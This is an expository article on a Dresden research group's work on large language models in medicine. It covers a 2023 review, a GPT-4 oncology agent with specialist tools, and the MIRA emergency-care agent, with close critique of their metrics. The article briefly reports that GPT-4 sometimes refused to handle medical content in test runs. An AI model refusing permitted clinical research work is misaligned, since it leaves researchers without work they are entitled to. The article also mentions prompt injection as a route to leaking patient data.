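# Jakob Kather's research group on large language models in medicine

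## The Dresden group and its 2023 review of language models in medicine

Jakob Nikolas Kather is an oncologist and professor of clinical artificial intelligence whose research group studies what large language models can do in medicine. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that responds in writing to text and, in some versions, to images. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology famous. Kather's group worked on cancer diagnosis before it turned to LLMs. In 2019 he and his colleagues published a neural network that predicts a genetic feature of digestive-tract tumors from microscope images of the tissue, and image analysis still takes up much of the Kather Lab's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence* page. Since 2023 the group has also reviewed the uses and dangers of LLMs and gone on to build systems that order tests and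 propose treatment in simulations.

The group developed at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health (EKFZ), which was established in September 2019 and belongs to the Technical University of Dresden and the city's university hospital. The Else Kröner Fresenius Foundation, a non-profit funder of medical research, is giving the center 40 million euros over ten years, after Dresden won a Germany-wide competition. Physicians and engineers at the center work on the same projects, and a regulatory office helps them turn prototypes into medical devices. Kather took up his chair there in June 2022 (TU Dresden, 2022). The center's profile page, *Prof. Jakob N. Kather*, lists his move to Heidelberg in October 2026; he remains affiliated with Dresden.

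Several researchers recur in the group's papers on language models. Jan Clusmann, a physician and postdoctoral researcher, shared first authorship of the 2023 review with Fiona Kolbinger and Hannah Sophie Muti, both from the Dresden surgery department. Dyke Ferber, who combines medical oncology with programming, develops the agents. Isabella Wiest, a physician in gastroenterology at Mannheim, leads the work on clinical text, according to the Kather Lab's *Team* page. Daniel Truhn is a professor at University Hospital Aachen, and Stephen Gilbert is professor of medical device regulatory science at the Dresden center. Ferber, Wiest, Truhn and Gilbert joined Kather on a 2024 editorial in *Nature Medicine* titled *Large language models could make natural language again the universal interface of healthcare*.

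### One patient, a chatbot and an agent

A patient recovering from an operation may develop ileus, in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. The bowel may only be sluggish after the surgery, or something may be physically blocking it. If it is blocked, prokinetics, which are drugs that stimulate the bowel, can kill the patient.

In *The future landscape of large language models in medicine*, Clusmann, Kolbinger and colleagues (2023) gave this case to the two models then behind ChatGPT. Writing as a doctor on a surgical ward, they asked which measures to start immediately. GPT-3.5 listed eight, the third being a prokinetic such as metoclopramide or erythromycin to "help move the blockage". The researchers could not reproduce the error with the newer GPT-4, which first listed an examination, laboratory tests and an abdominal X-ray or CT scan, then fasting, intravenous fluids and possibly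 a tube to empty the stomach.

The advice to give a prokinetic is a hallucination in the broad sense, meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Prokinetics do stimulate the bowel, and nothing in the wording would warn a reader who did not already know the danger.

Retrieval-augmented generation is one common remedy. Before the model answers, software looks up relevant documents, in this case perhaps the hospital's guideline on bowel obstruction, and adds them to the question so that the model can use and cite them. The model would then have the warning about prokinetics. But a guideline can't show whether this particular patient has a blockage, so somebody still has to order the scan.

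An agent could do that. An agent is an LLM that works through a task in several steps, choosing which tools to use and acting on what they return. A tool is any program or database that the agent can call, such as a literature search, an image classifier or a laboratory order form. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Ferber and Kather, define agents in much the same way, as systems designed to reason, plan and invoke tools autonomously. For the ileus patient, an agent would read the chart, order the CT scan, read the report and only then propose treatment. A chatbot that answers once leaves these steps to the doctor because, as *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (2025) points out, a model called once cannot adapt to information that emerges later.

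### What the review expected

When the review came out in October 2023, agents of this kind were receiving little attention. Clusmann and colleagues wrote about chatbots, in an article that the journal labels a Perspective. They surveyed the literature and collected example answers, but they did not score the models on a set of cases. All the example answers come from versions of 3 May 2023, so they do not show how current models perform.

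In patient care, the authors saw the models largely as go-betweens. A model can put a report full of medical terms into plain language or translate it for a patient who does not speak the doctor's language. It is available at any hour, and patients may find it easier to ask a machine about addiction or a sexually transmitted disease. For clinicians, the main benefit would be help with paperwork, which takes up around 25% of their working day and which a model could reduce by converting free-text notes into structured records. The authors expected empathy to remain a human task.

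The evidence behind these hopes was uneven. For medical knowledge, the authors could cite GPT-4's scores, which exceeded the pass mark on every step of the US medical licensing examination. But they only thought it likely that plain-language explanations would help patients keep to their treatment.

They expected researchers to use the models to summarize a fast-growing literature, extract data from unstructured files and write code for clinicians who cannot program. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a clumsy paragraph containing the false claim that microsatellite instability (the tumor feature from Kather's 2019 paper) occurs only in colorectal cancer, and asked for the content to be corrected. GPT-3.5 corrected only the grammar, whereas GPT-4 also corrected the false claim. Because the answers changed from one model version to the next, the authors urged researchers to document their prompts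 and the exact version used.

The authors thought students could use LLMs to practice taking a history from a simulated patient, or to have a difficult idea explained at whatever level they needed. Calculators freed mathematics lessons from long arithmetic, and the internet made memorizing less important in medicine. The authors worried that using LLMs for reasoning as well might leave future doctors without practice in it. They wanted every student to have a basic introduction to LLMs and their biases.

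The dangers in the review attach to these same uses:

- Misinformation came first, since the authors knew of no mechanism that would ensure a correct output.
- Models reproduce biases in their training text about race, gender, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Crude corrections carry a risk of their own: a model steered away from treating men and women differently might overlook that the two can have different symptoms.
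- Patient data can leak, or an attacker can extract them with a prompt injection, a malicious instruction slipped into the model's input. The authors suggested building models into secure, independent applications in place of the public ChatGPT page.
- Fluent machine-written text makes scientific misconduct easier and makes it harder to verify who wrote a paper and whether its references hold up.
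- A model is not accountable for its errors, and the companies behind the leading models did not disclose their training data. The authors called for non-commercial, open-source models so that a few firms would not control access to medical knowledge.

Kather declared consulting work for three companies and lecture fees from several drug and healthcare firms. None of them made the chatbots under review.

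### The argument, tested against 89 studies

The review's main argument is that language models widen access to medical knowledge, because they hold real knowledge and can express it in words almost anyone understands, but that they express false statements just as fluently. Patients and students often cannot tell which statements are false, and in medicine a false statement can kill. The authors conclude that safety, validity and ethical concerns must be addressed before anyone uses the models in medicine.

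*Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a later review co-written by Kather and Truhn, provides a check on most of these steps. The reviewers searched five databases, started from 4,349 records and kept 89 studies from 29 medical specialties, nearly all published in 2023. In 84 of the 89, researchers had tested a model as a medical chatbot, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made up almost 80% of the models examined. The reviewers coded every limitation that the studies reported, so their figures are counts of studies that reported a problem at least once, not error rates. They did not pool performance results because the study designs differed too much.

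The evidence for wider access is weaker than one might expect. Busch and colleagues accept that general-purpose models pass medical exams, but they note that the exam questions may have been in the training data and that passing does not amount to practical competence. In almost all of the 22 studies that assessed the complexity of the answers, the text was above the sixth-grade reading level that the American Medical Association recommends. Of the 89 studies, 88 tested models in English, two in Arabic and two in Mandarin. The reviewers included only articles available in English, which may skew that count, but the models' ability to overcome language barriers for patients remains largely untested.

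Of the 89 studies, 78 reported incorrect output, and 38 described hallucinations in the narrow sense of invented information. Busch and colleagues think the word "hallucination" obscures other kinds of error, and they distinguish, for example, general knowledge applied to a situation where it does not hold. The prokinetic advice would be an error of this kind. GPT-4 avoided both of GPT-3.5's mistakes in the 2023 examples, which raises the question of how far the problem persists in better models. In 2026, the group's safety review, which the center summarizes in *Large Language Models in Medicine*, still listed plausible but incorrect answers as a risk.

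Sixty-eight studies reported incomplete answers, a problem that Clusmann and colleagues had discussed much less. Busch and colleagues compare two errors from nuclear medicine. In one, a chatbot invented a warning that patients might have to fast before a bone scan, which may do no harm. In the other, the answer contained nothing false but left out that patients must give up caffeine before a stress test of the heart's blood supply. A patient who follows that answer will probably have to repeat or postpone the examination.

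The step about readers had the least support in 2023. Clusmann and colleagues cited a study in which people struggled to tell machine-written scientific abstracts from human ones, but that study tested whether people could recognize who wrote a text, not whether it was true. An experienced surgeon would presumably have caught the prokinetic error at once, but a student on a first placement might not, and a patient at home would have even less knowledge to judge it by. The argument is therefore stronger for students and patients than for experienced surgeons, but the review does not measure how often any of them are misled.

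Thirty-nine studies rated output as unsafe, and 26 of these described some of it as harmful. These ratings apply to the text and do not show how many patients acted on bad advice or what happened to them.

In the later review, only six studies identified bias, fewer than for any other danger. Busch and colleagues suggest that developers' safeguards may have worked, or that most researchers may not have looked for bias because it was rarely their main question. The second explanation seems more likely, since the reviewers themselves call bias hard to detect.

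The premises about error and danger are better supported than the premise about access, and they justify the call for caution in the clinic. Busch and colleagues similarly concluded that the models were not reliable enough for autonomous medical use and that treatment advice needed consistent expert validation. They were less strict about general questions from patients, who already use chatbots much as they use a search engine. For those patients, chatbots should be compared with whatever they would otherwise have read, or with no advice at all, but the 2023 review does not include this comparison. The later review cannot show whether the models reduce doctors' paperwork, because it excluded research aimed only at clinicians.

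The review's findings also go out of date quickly, as its authors admit. They recorded limited internet access as a weakness in 22 studies, although GPT-4 had been able to browse the web since May 2023.

### From retrieval to agents

In March 2026, Truhn and Kather wrote in *Large language models in healthcare*, a two-page article in *Nature Reviews Nephrology*, that the models are evolving from tools for retrieving information towards agentic systems that support complex decisions. They think the models could reshape diagnosis, make care more efficient and reduce health inequities, though key challenges remain.

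Kather's group was helping to build the field it described. It had by then published an oncology agent based on GPT-4, and later in 2026 it presented MIRA, an agent that works through emergency cases in a simulated hospital. The 89 earlier studies, with their English prompts and difficult reading levels, offer little support for the hope of reducing inequities. The shift to agents also changes the consequences of an error. On the surgical ward, a doctor reads a chatbot's list and can strike out the metoclopramide. An agent with permission to order the CT scan might also have permission to order the drug, in which case the order has to be checked before it goes through.

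## The oncology agent that combines a language model with specialist tools

The group's oncology agent analyses existing files and writes treatment advice for a doctor to read. It cannot order scans or drugs. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues built it around GPT-4, which plans the work and draws the conclusions (*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, 2025). Specialist programs supply image findings that GPT-4 cannot detect and information about current treatment that it lacks.

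The alternative is a single model trained on every kind of medical data, which Google has pursued with Med-PaLM M and Med-Gemini. Ferber and colleagues doubt that such a model can match narrow models at predicting a rare mutation or measuring a tumor to the millimeter. The single model would also have to be retrained to stay up to date, whereas the agent only needs a new guideline in its library. No single organization holds data from every specialty, but a hospital with a large collection of tissue slides can train a slide model and make it available to the agent. Doctors and regulators can then examine that model separately.

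Of the arguments for specialist tools, the one about images is the most likely to weaken as general models improve. In their review *Precision oncology*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite work in which GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, was given only a few examples in its prompt and came close to purpose-built networks or beat them at classifying colorectal tissue and finding breast cancer in lymph nodes. The case for tools is stronger when the answer isn't in the image, because a model can't learn from training which drug was approved last month or how large a patient's tumor was in September.

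### A patient with bile duct cancer

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024) had posted an earlier version of the study as a preprint, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology*, which includes the agent's tool results and full answers. One of its fictional patients, Ms. Xing, is 33 and has cholangiocellular carcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts. Surgeons removed the tumor, and she then had six months of chemotherapy. In September 2023, an MRI showed that the cancer had spread to her liver, and she started two other chemotherapy drugs. By February 2024, fluid was repeatedly collecting in her abdomen.

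Her doctor has a new MRI scan and asks whether the metastasis has grown. The doctor also wants treatment options for the next day's tumor board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a plan, and asks for a search of Google and PubMed, an index of medical literature. GPT-4 used its tools as follows:

1. It sent both MRI images to MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in a scan, with the position of the metastasis taken from the radiology reports. The outlined area was 133 square units in September and 518 in February. GPT-4 compared the two and found growth by a factor of 3.89, so the cancer had progressed.
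2. It looked up two genetic changes from her biopsy report in OncoKB, a database that links mutations to drugs. For V600E, a mutation in the growth-control gene BRAF, OncoKB returned the drugs dabrafenib and trametinib. For a fusion of the genes CD74 and ROS1, it returned crizotinib and similar drugs, which have approval for lung cancer.
3. The Google search added another pair of drugs, encorafenib and binimetinib. PubMed returned nothing specific to her combination of cancer and mutations.
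4. It ran the group's vision transformers, a type of neural network for images, on a slide of tumor tissue. They look for mutations in BRAF and in KRAS, another growth-control gene, and for microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA that makes immunotherapy more likely to work. They predicted a BRAF mutation, as in the biopsy report, but no MSI, although the report had listed it as high.

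The growth calculation used the areas that MedSAM returned, so GPT-4 had to run MedSAM first. In another case, Mrs. Williams's, GPT-4 used the slide models to confirm a suspected BRAF mutation and then queried OncoKB about treatments for it.

GPT-4 chose which tools to use, but the system always searched a library of medical documents afterwards. The library held about 6,800 documents from six sources, including American, European and German oncology guidelines. GPT-4 used the tool results and the patient's history to split the doctor's question into as many as 12 narrower ones. Software turned each of these into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked the 40 passages with the most similar numbers. A passage about a drug that isn't approved for lung cancer can closely resemble a question about drugs that are, so a separate model re-sorted the passages and kept the best ten.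 GPT-4 received these with source numbers and was instructed to cite a source for every one or two sentences. It then wrote its answer and checked it once against the sources.

For Ms. Xing, the agent proposed dabrafenib and trametinib, and cited a guideline passage for FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination. It noted the conflict over MSI and advised resolving it, since confirmed MSI would make the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab an option. The clinicians who rated the answers had also expected the agent to ask why she had not received durvalumab, an immunotherapy drug that is part of the standard first treatment in European guidelines. The answer mentions neither durvalumab nor the fluid in her abdomen.

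### The test and its figures

The published study has 20 such cases, mostly cancers of the digestive system. Ferber and colleagues combined invented patient histories with real images. Most of the CT and MRI images came from University Hospital Aachen, and the tissue slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. Each case had three or four tasks on average. The agent answered each case once, although the researchers restarted a run whenever GPT-4 refused to handle the medical content.

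Four certified clinicians with expertise in oncology rated the answers independently. The majority vote decided the final rating, and ties went to the least favorable rating. The researchers listed the necessary tools and expected content without seeing the model's answers, but they knew which system they were assessing during the ratings.

| Measure | Preprint, 11 cases | Published study, 20 cases |
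|---|---|---|
| Required tool calls that succeeded | 32 of 33 (97.0%) | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Statements rated correct | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Statements rated harmful | 3 of 140 (2.1%) | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that matched the statement | 141 of 171 (82.5%) | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |
| Expected items covered | 63 of 67 (94.0%) | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Sub-questions answered | 33 of 37 (89.2%) | 63 of 67 (94.0%) |

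The agent's reported accuracy of 91.0% is the share of its statements that were correct. The published study's abstract says instead that the agent reached correct conclusions "in 91.0% of cases", and the university's press release, TU Dresden's *AI agents for oncology* (2025), repeats the phrase. Each answer contains about a dozen statements, so an answer can be mostly right and still include a dangerous recommendation. The clinicians rated a statement as harmful if, for example, it advised a treatment that the patient should not have. If the six harmful statements fell in six different answers, they would affect almost a third of the patients.

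Four of the five success rates fell between the preprint and the published study, although both used the same GPT-4 model. Ferber and colleagues increased the number of cases from 11 to 20 and slightly raised a setting that controls how much the model's output varies, but they do not explain the lower scores. When they varied the patients' age, sex and origin in 300 combinations, performance depended mainly on how many tools a case required. However, the average number of required calls per case barely changed between the two versions, from 3.0 to 3.2. The new cases may have been harder in other ways, or the difference may be chance, since eight missed calls account for the whole shortfall in tool use. The published figures are the safer estimate because they come from more cases.

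### GPT-4 with and without its tools

The agent scored 87.2% and GPT-4 alone scored 30.3% on what the abstract calls "decision-making accuracy". This is the coverage of expected items in the table. The clinicians expected 109 items across the 20 answers, such as a particular drug combination or the recognition that a tumor had grown. The agent covered 95 of them and GPT-4 alone covered 33. The score does not measure how many treatment plans were right as a whole, and an answer loses no points for adding bad advice.

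GPT-4 alone had instructions to reason step by step, but it had no tools or guidelines. The preprint's expected items for Mrs. Brown, who has colorectal cancer, include growth of her liver metastases, a KRAS mutation and the advice to stop panitumumab, an antibody that does not work against tumors with that mutation. Without the scan or the slide, a model or an oncologist could only guess at these. In some cases GPT-4 alone replied that it could not solve the problem and offered hypothetical answers, which is reasonable without the data. In others it wrongly asserted that the disease had progressed or that there was no sign of it.

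The comparison is a fair test for a doctor who wonders whether pasting a case history into a chatbot would be enough. A fair test of whether specialist tools are the best way to supply the missing information would have given GPT-4 the images themselves, or the same findings in writing from a radiologist and a laboratory. The comparison also does not separate the contribution of the tools from that of the guidelines.

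Performance with the same tools depended heavily on the language model. The researchers also gave the tools to two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used a slightly shorter prompt. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required tool calls and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%. Llama also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, some of which used made-up tumor locations.

### Conflicting results, weak citations and missing data

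The agent has to detect when a tool is wrong. Mr. Doe, another patient in the preprint, recalls that a laboratory found a BRAF mutation in his colorectal cancer. The slide model estimated a 0.48 probability of a mutation and reported the gene as normal. The agent pointed out the discrepancy, recommended a confirmatory test and set out what to do if the mutation was present.

The agent was less careful with Mrs. Smith, who was taking panitumumab for colorectal cancer. A biopsy in 2023 had shown a normal KRAS gene. The slide model now gave a 0.52 probability of a KRAS mutation, barely over the threshold, and the agent concluded that the cancer had become resistant and advised against continuing panitumumab. This is plausible, because tumors can acquire such mutations during treatment. But the agent suggested further testing only to identify the type of KRAS mutation, not to confirm that there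 was one, even though the report on a recent biopsy was still pending. For Mrs. Adams, the same tool returned a probability only 0.04 lower, at 0.48, and the agent treated her KRAS gene as normal and antibodies like panitumumab as an option.

The scoring would not have caught an incorrect tool result here, because the clinicians' list for Mrs. Smith included the KRAS mutation and the advice to stop panitumumab. In the list for Ms. Xing, the clinicians explicitly treated the tool's MSI result as correct. Ferber and colleagues report in the preprint that the slide models were correct in all seven cases with slides. The preprint cases therefore test whether the agent detects a conflict, but not whether it can recover from a result known to be false.

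Citations are supposed to let a doctor catch such mistakes. In the published study, 59 of the 257 citations led to a passage that did not support the statement, and four led to one that contradicted it, so about one citation in four failed. Ferber and colleagues take the low number of contradictions as a sign that hallucinations are limited, but an irrelevant citation still leaves the doctor with an unsupported claim. *Improved precision oncology question-answering using agentic LLM*, a 2024 preprint from outside the group, lists irrelevant passages, lost context and poor re-sorting as weaknesses of simple retrieval systems. Ferber and colleagues used general-purpose search models and suggest trying medical ones and adding exact keyword searches for rare diseases.

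The agent may cite a guideline accurately even when the recommendation does not fit the patient. For Mrs. Williams, whose colorectal cancer had grown during chemotherapy, it suggested pembrolizumab and cited a guideline that recommends the drug as a first treatment. The clinicians had expected a different immunotherapy, ipilimumab with nivolumab, because she was already past her first treatment. A doctor checking the citation would also have to notice that the recommendation was for an earlier point in treatment.

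The agent handled missing data better. Mr. Garcia had no tissue slides on file, so the agent listed separate treatment options for each possible genetic result and asked where to find the slides. Mr. Zu had no slides either, but the agent still tried the mutation tool, using his name instead of a valid patient number, and the call failed. It reported the failure and recommended genetic testing without inventing a result. The test allowed only one exchange per case, so nobody could answer the agent's requests.

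### Limits of the study and the age of its model

Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and name the small number of cases as its main limitation. The agent received single images, usually selected by a radiologist, instead of whole scans, and one-page histories instead of the hundreds of documents in a real patient file. The individual tools also need better validation. The researchers trained and tested the slide models on data from the same archive, and GPT-4V's training data may have included some of the public scans. The KRAS and BRAF models were trained on colorectal tissue, so their use on Ms. Xing's bile duct cancer is doubtful.

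The researchers want doctors to keep full authority over the final decision. Kather told TU Dresden that such agents are meant to support clinicians, "but by no means to replace them". The results fit that role, as long as the doctor has time to check the tools' output as well as the agent's written answer.

The base model, gpt-4-0125-preview, dates from January 2024. It was more than a year old when the study appeared in June 2025 and is now nearly three. Guo and colleagues already name GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as typical models for text and images, so the 87.5% for tool use is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. A newer model might be more likely to flag a KRAS probability of 0.52 as uncertain, but the slide model's prediction would still be just as uncertain.

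The group's later work on MIRA did not test cancer treatment again. In July 2026, the review *Agentic AI in medicine* found that researchers had still tested oncology agents mostly in simulations or on past cases.

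## MIRA, an agent that handles whole emergency cases in a simulated hospital

The group's next agent, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), orders tests, prescribes drugs and books operations itself, while the oncology agent reads files and writes advice but leaves the rest to a doctor. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, call MIRA autonomous because no human intervenes from the first question to the patient until admission to a ward.

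MIRA works in a sealed test version of an electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software in which staff store patient data and order tests, drugs and procedures. A second language model plays the patient. "Autonomous" therefore describes how the researchers ran the test and does not mean that any hospital lets MIRA act alone. The researchers say that medical agents should not currently be designed to replace health professionals.

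### An appendicitis case from first question to admission

MIRA starts with one line stating the patient's main symptom, such as abdominal pain. The simulated patient has the history of present illness, the part of the hospital's notes that describes how the symptoms began and developed. Its instructions are to answer only from this text, to keep back any diagnosis in it, and to say "I don't know" when the text contains no answer. A typical case of appendicitis then runs as follows:

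1. MIRA asks about the symptoms through a chat.
2. It calls a planning tool, which passes the conversation, any results and a description of all the tools to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The tool returns a plan in several steps. MIRA itself runs on GPT-4o.
3. It requests a physical examination. MIRA can't press on an abdomen, so the software returns the findings that a doctor wrote down at the time.
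4. It orders blood tests and then a scan, specifying the type of scan and the body region. It receives the written radiology report, not the images.
5. It prescribes drugs, with the dose, route and frequency.
6. It searches a catalog of procedures in ordinary words, finds the removal of the appendix by keyhole surgery and requests it.
7. It adjusts the drugs around the operation and admits the patient with a working diagnosis, which closes the case.

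These steps use eight of MIRA's 11 tools. Two others order urine and microbiology tests, and the last opens earlier medical findings, but only for patients with pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues count more than 85,000 options across the tools, of which more than 80,000 are procedure codes. For blood tests, MIRA chooses from 246 values.

A language model produces its output in small pieces, and the software blocks any piece that would not lead to a code on the list. MIRA therefore cannot order a blood test that does not exist. It can still order a real test that the patient does not need, or a CT scan of the wrong part of the body. The dose field accepts any number, so the software would also accept an order for a tenfold overdose.

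### The Boston cases and the ten physicians

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from about 300,000 people treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Ferber and colleagues picked eight diseases and used test results only from the first 24 hours. Two physicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen cases and excluded 26 because essential information was missing, such as a chest X-ray taken at another hospital. The remaining 574 cases include 148 of appendicitis, 129 of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and 90 of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), but only 29 of pneumonia and 23 of pancreatic cancer.

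Two groups of German physicians worked through 311 of these cases with the same simulated patient and tools, which they operated through a screen resembling hospital software. One group consisted of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other consisted of a radiologist, a specialist in blood diseases and cancer, and four residents still in specialist training. Each group divided the cases among its members, with one physician per case.

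MIRA reached the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed the diagnosis in two of the 148 patients with appendicitis, but was less accurate for urinary tract infections (77.6%) and pneumonia (72.4%). On the shared cases, it made about 30 more correct diagnoses than the board-certified physicians and about 50 more than the mixed group.

| Measure | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Mixed group of six |
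|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, 311 shared cases | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Physical examination requested | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the hospital's blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of the hospital's imaging requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians was widest for pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), where it scored 95.2% and they scored 78.6%. The differences were marginal for pulmonary embolism and cholecystitis, and MIRA equaled the physicians for pancreatic cancer.

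Of the blood values the hospital had measured for each patient, MIRA typically requested seven more than a board-certified physician did. One referee objected that an agent which gains accuracy by ordering more tests "is not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". Ferber and colleagues replied that the extra tests were mostly cheap ones, such as electrolytes, and that the physicians requested slightly more imaging, which costs more and can expose patients to radiation. They also pointed out that MIRA requested only half of the blood values the hospital had measured. That comparison leaves out tests that MIRA ordered and the hospital did not. A second measure counts them and penalizes an extra test twice as heavily as a missed one. By that measure, too, MIRA's blood tests and imaging were closer to the hospital's than those of either group of physicians. The researchers proposed a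 cost-tracking agent for future versions, but they did not run MIRA with a limit on tests to see how much of its lead it would keep.

The researchers compared treatment only for patients whom both sides had diagnosed correctly. MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures the hospital had recorded, while the board-certified physicians requested 38.3%. In the full set, MIRA requested all 124 keyhole appendix removals. On average, its prescriptions followed current guidelines 35 percentage points more often than those of the board-certified physicians and 36 points more often than those of the mixed group. One of the largest gaps was in intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. MIRA's choice of antibiotics fully matched the guidelines only for pneumonia.

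Some of the gap in guideline adherence may come from how hospitals divide work. According to Kather's supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, emergency physicians often leave supportive treatment to the ward, whereas MIRA tended to order it at once. A doctor who left fluids for the ward to start would lose points without having given bad care.

### What the referees objected to

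The published *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies, covers four rounds of review and shows how much the study changed. The agent was called AIDOC until a referee pointed out that a radiology company already used that name.

The first manuscript compared MIRA only with the mixed group, and all three main referees thought this group too small or too junior. One of the residents had only just passed the licensing exam. Ferber and colleagues then recruited the four board-certified physicians and repeated the comparison, and MIRA's lead fell from almost 17 points to almost 10. One referee had asked for specialists in emergency medicine, but Germany has no board certification in that field, and residents do most of the work in its emergency departments.

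The new group is a fairer standard, but it is still only four people. The statistical test shows that the lead is unlikely to be due to which patients happened to be sampled, but not how four other specialists would have done.

A referee also thought that the task suited software better than doctors. The researchers answered that both sides had the same tools and information, and that only MIRA was limited to 20 conversation turns. However, they had deliberately left out the ready-made panels doctors usually use to order a set of blood values. The physicians had to tick each value separately, which is tedious for a person but not for a model, so the interface may account for part of the difference in blood tests. When a referee suggested asking the physicians how realistic the simulation felt, the researchers declined because too much time had passed. They argued that ten physicians had completed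 the task successfully, but that doesn't show the simulation was realistic.

Another objection was that GPT-4o scored many of the answers, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Ferber and colleagues had a board-certified physician check samples of the ratings without knowing whether MIRA or a human had produced each answer. His ratings matched GPT-4o's on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses and 94.5% of 256 guideline ratings, and the disagreements did not favor either side. This answers most of the concern, because even if every disagreement over a diagnosis were a GPT-4o error in MIRA's favor, MIRA's lead of almost ten points would shrink but not disappear.

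The referees were right about the medication score, which gave no credit when physicians wrote "continue home meds", as they might on a busy shift. The first version reported that MIRA had listed 94.6% of the drugs patients were already taking at home and the physicians 5.1%, but some physicians had used that phrase instead of listing the drugs. After the researchers gave it full credit, MIRA's recall, the share of the correct drugs that it listed, was 95.2%, compared with 12.5% for the board-certified physicians and 18.1% for the mixed group. Precision, the share of listed drugs that were correct, was about 99% or higher for everyone.

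So the physicians left drugs out but hardly ever added wrong ones. The researchers moved this comparison to the supplement, where Kather describes it as a test of complete documentation, not as proof that AI is clinically superior. It does suggest a plausible use, since MIRA listed all 26 of one patient's drugs, which an emergency doctor may have little time to do.

### Safety checks and their size

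The referees also noted the lack of any check for dangerous prescriptions, and Ferber and colleagues added several. A board-certified physician screened MIRA's orders for 56 patients. He found no severe drug interactions, no prescriptions that conflicted with an allergy or poor kidney function, no unsafe opioid orders and no drug combinations likely to disturb the heart rhythm. He could rate a prescription "likely safe" if nothing in the record contradicted it.

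The reviewer noted duplicate treatment in three patients. MIRA had ordered an anti-nausea drug twice for one. For another, it had correctly combined two blood thinners but had not written down when to stop the first. The third, a diabetic patient with dangerously high potassium, received an extra dose of insulin to lower it, and the reviewer wanted clearer instructions. The most common error among the 468 prescriptions for the 56 patients was the route, such as by mouth or into a vein, which was wrong in 15.

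If a serious error occurred in one patient in 20, a sample of 56 would still have about a 6% chance of containing none. The screen can therefore rule out frequent serious errors but not rare ones, which matter in a department that treats thousands of patients. When a referee called the sample limited, the researchers added medication analyses of all 311 shared cases. They found no clear errors among the drugs MIRA had started for other acute problems or symptoms, although four patients with pulmonary embolism received antibiotics they may not have needed.

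A separate experiment tested whether a modified MIRA could identify which patients needed hospital admission. The researchers constructed 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism and based the correct decisions on two standard clinical scores, which MIRA did not receive. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, and also nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Six of those nine were among the 20 pulmonary embolism patients who could have gone home. Unneeded admissions are safer than missed ones, though they would take up beds. The researchers wrote the 80 cases as four versions of each of 20 original cases, so they are less varied than 80 separate cases would be.

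The last check changed the simulated patient's behavior or traits in six ways, such as making the patient very anxious, convinced of having cancer, or able to speak only French. The researchers ran each variation on the same 80 patients, ten per disease. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5) in the variation described as "different sex". The fall was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six variations (P = 0.129), and Ferber and colleagues conclude that performance was stable.

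That conclusion is too strong. A fall of 10 percentage points means MIRA got eight fewer patients right out of 80. The sample is too small to tell whether this was chance or a real loss, and a real loss of that size would matter to patients. With only ten patients per disease, the test has even less power to show whether one disease is affected more than another. A larger run of this one variation would be cheap, since both the doctor and the patient are software.

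### What the simulation leaves out

The Boston hospital admitted every patient in the main benchmark, and the standard version of MIRA cannot send anyone home. MIMIC-IV lacks the necessary notes for patients discharged straight from the emergency department. The 80 constructed cases fill this gap for two of the eight diseases.

The selection of cases also removed some of the patients for whom a second opinion might be most useful. An automatic step kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched the one at discharge, which excluded those whom the hospital had admitted under a completely different diagnosis. The benchmark therefore can't show whether MIRA would have caught the Boston doctors' mistakes. When a referee complained that ambiguous cases had been excluded, the researchers replied that they had excluded only cases with missing data. That is true of the 26 cases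 that the physicians later removed, but not of those removed by the automatic step.

The simulated patient is probably more orderly than a real one. Its story comes from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known, and a peer reviewer called the simulated patient a "perfect historian". In tests by Ferber and colleagues, it gave consistent answers to rephrased questions in 99.4% of 622 comparisons. It never revealed the diagnosis prematurely, either in 933 conversations or in response to 880 attempts to trick it. In a sample of 80 conversations, fewer than half of the patient's statements were relevant to the diagnosis.

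These tests show that the simulated patient does not give the answer away, but not that it rambles, forgets or contradicts itself as a frightened person in pain might. The researchers point out that the physicians faced the same patient, so any advantage was equal. That is only partly convincing, because doctors normally rely on seeing the patient and lose this in a typed conversation, whereas a text model never had it.

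If MIRA or a physician ordered a test that the hospital had not run, the software returned no result. The researchers preferred this to having a model invent a plausible value, which could have been wrong without anyone noticing. But it also means that a different, equally sensible approach to the diagnosis may call for tests that have no results. Any result that does come back also reveals that the original doctors thought the test worth doing.

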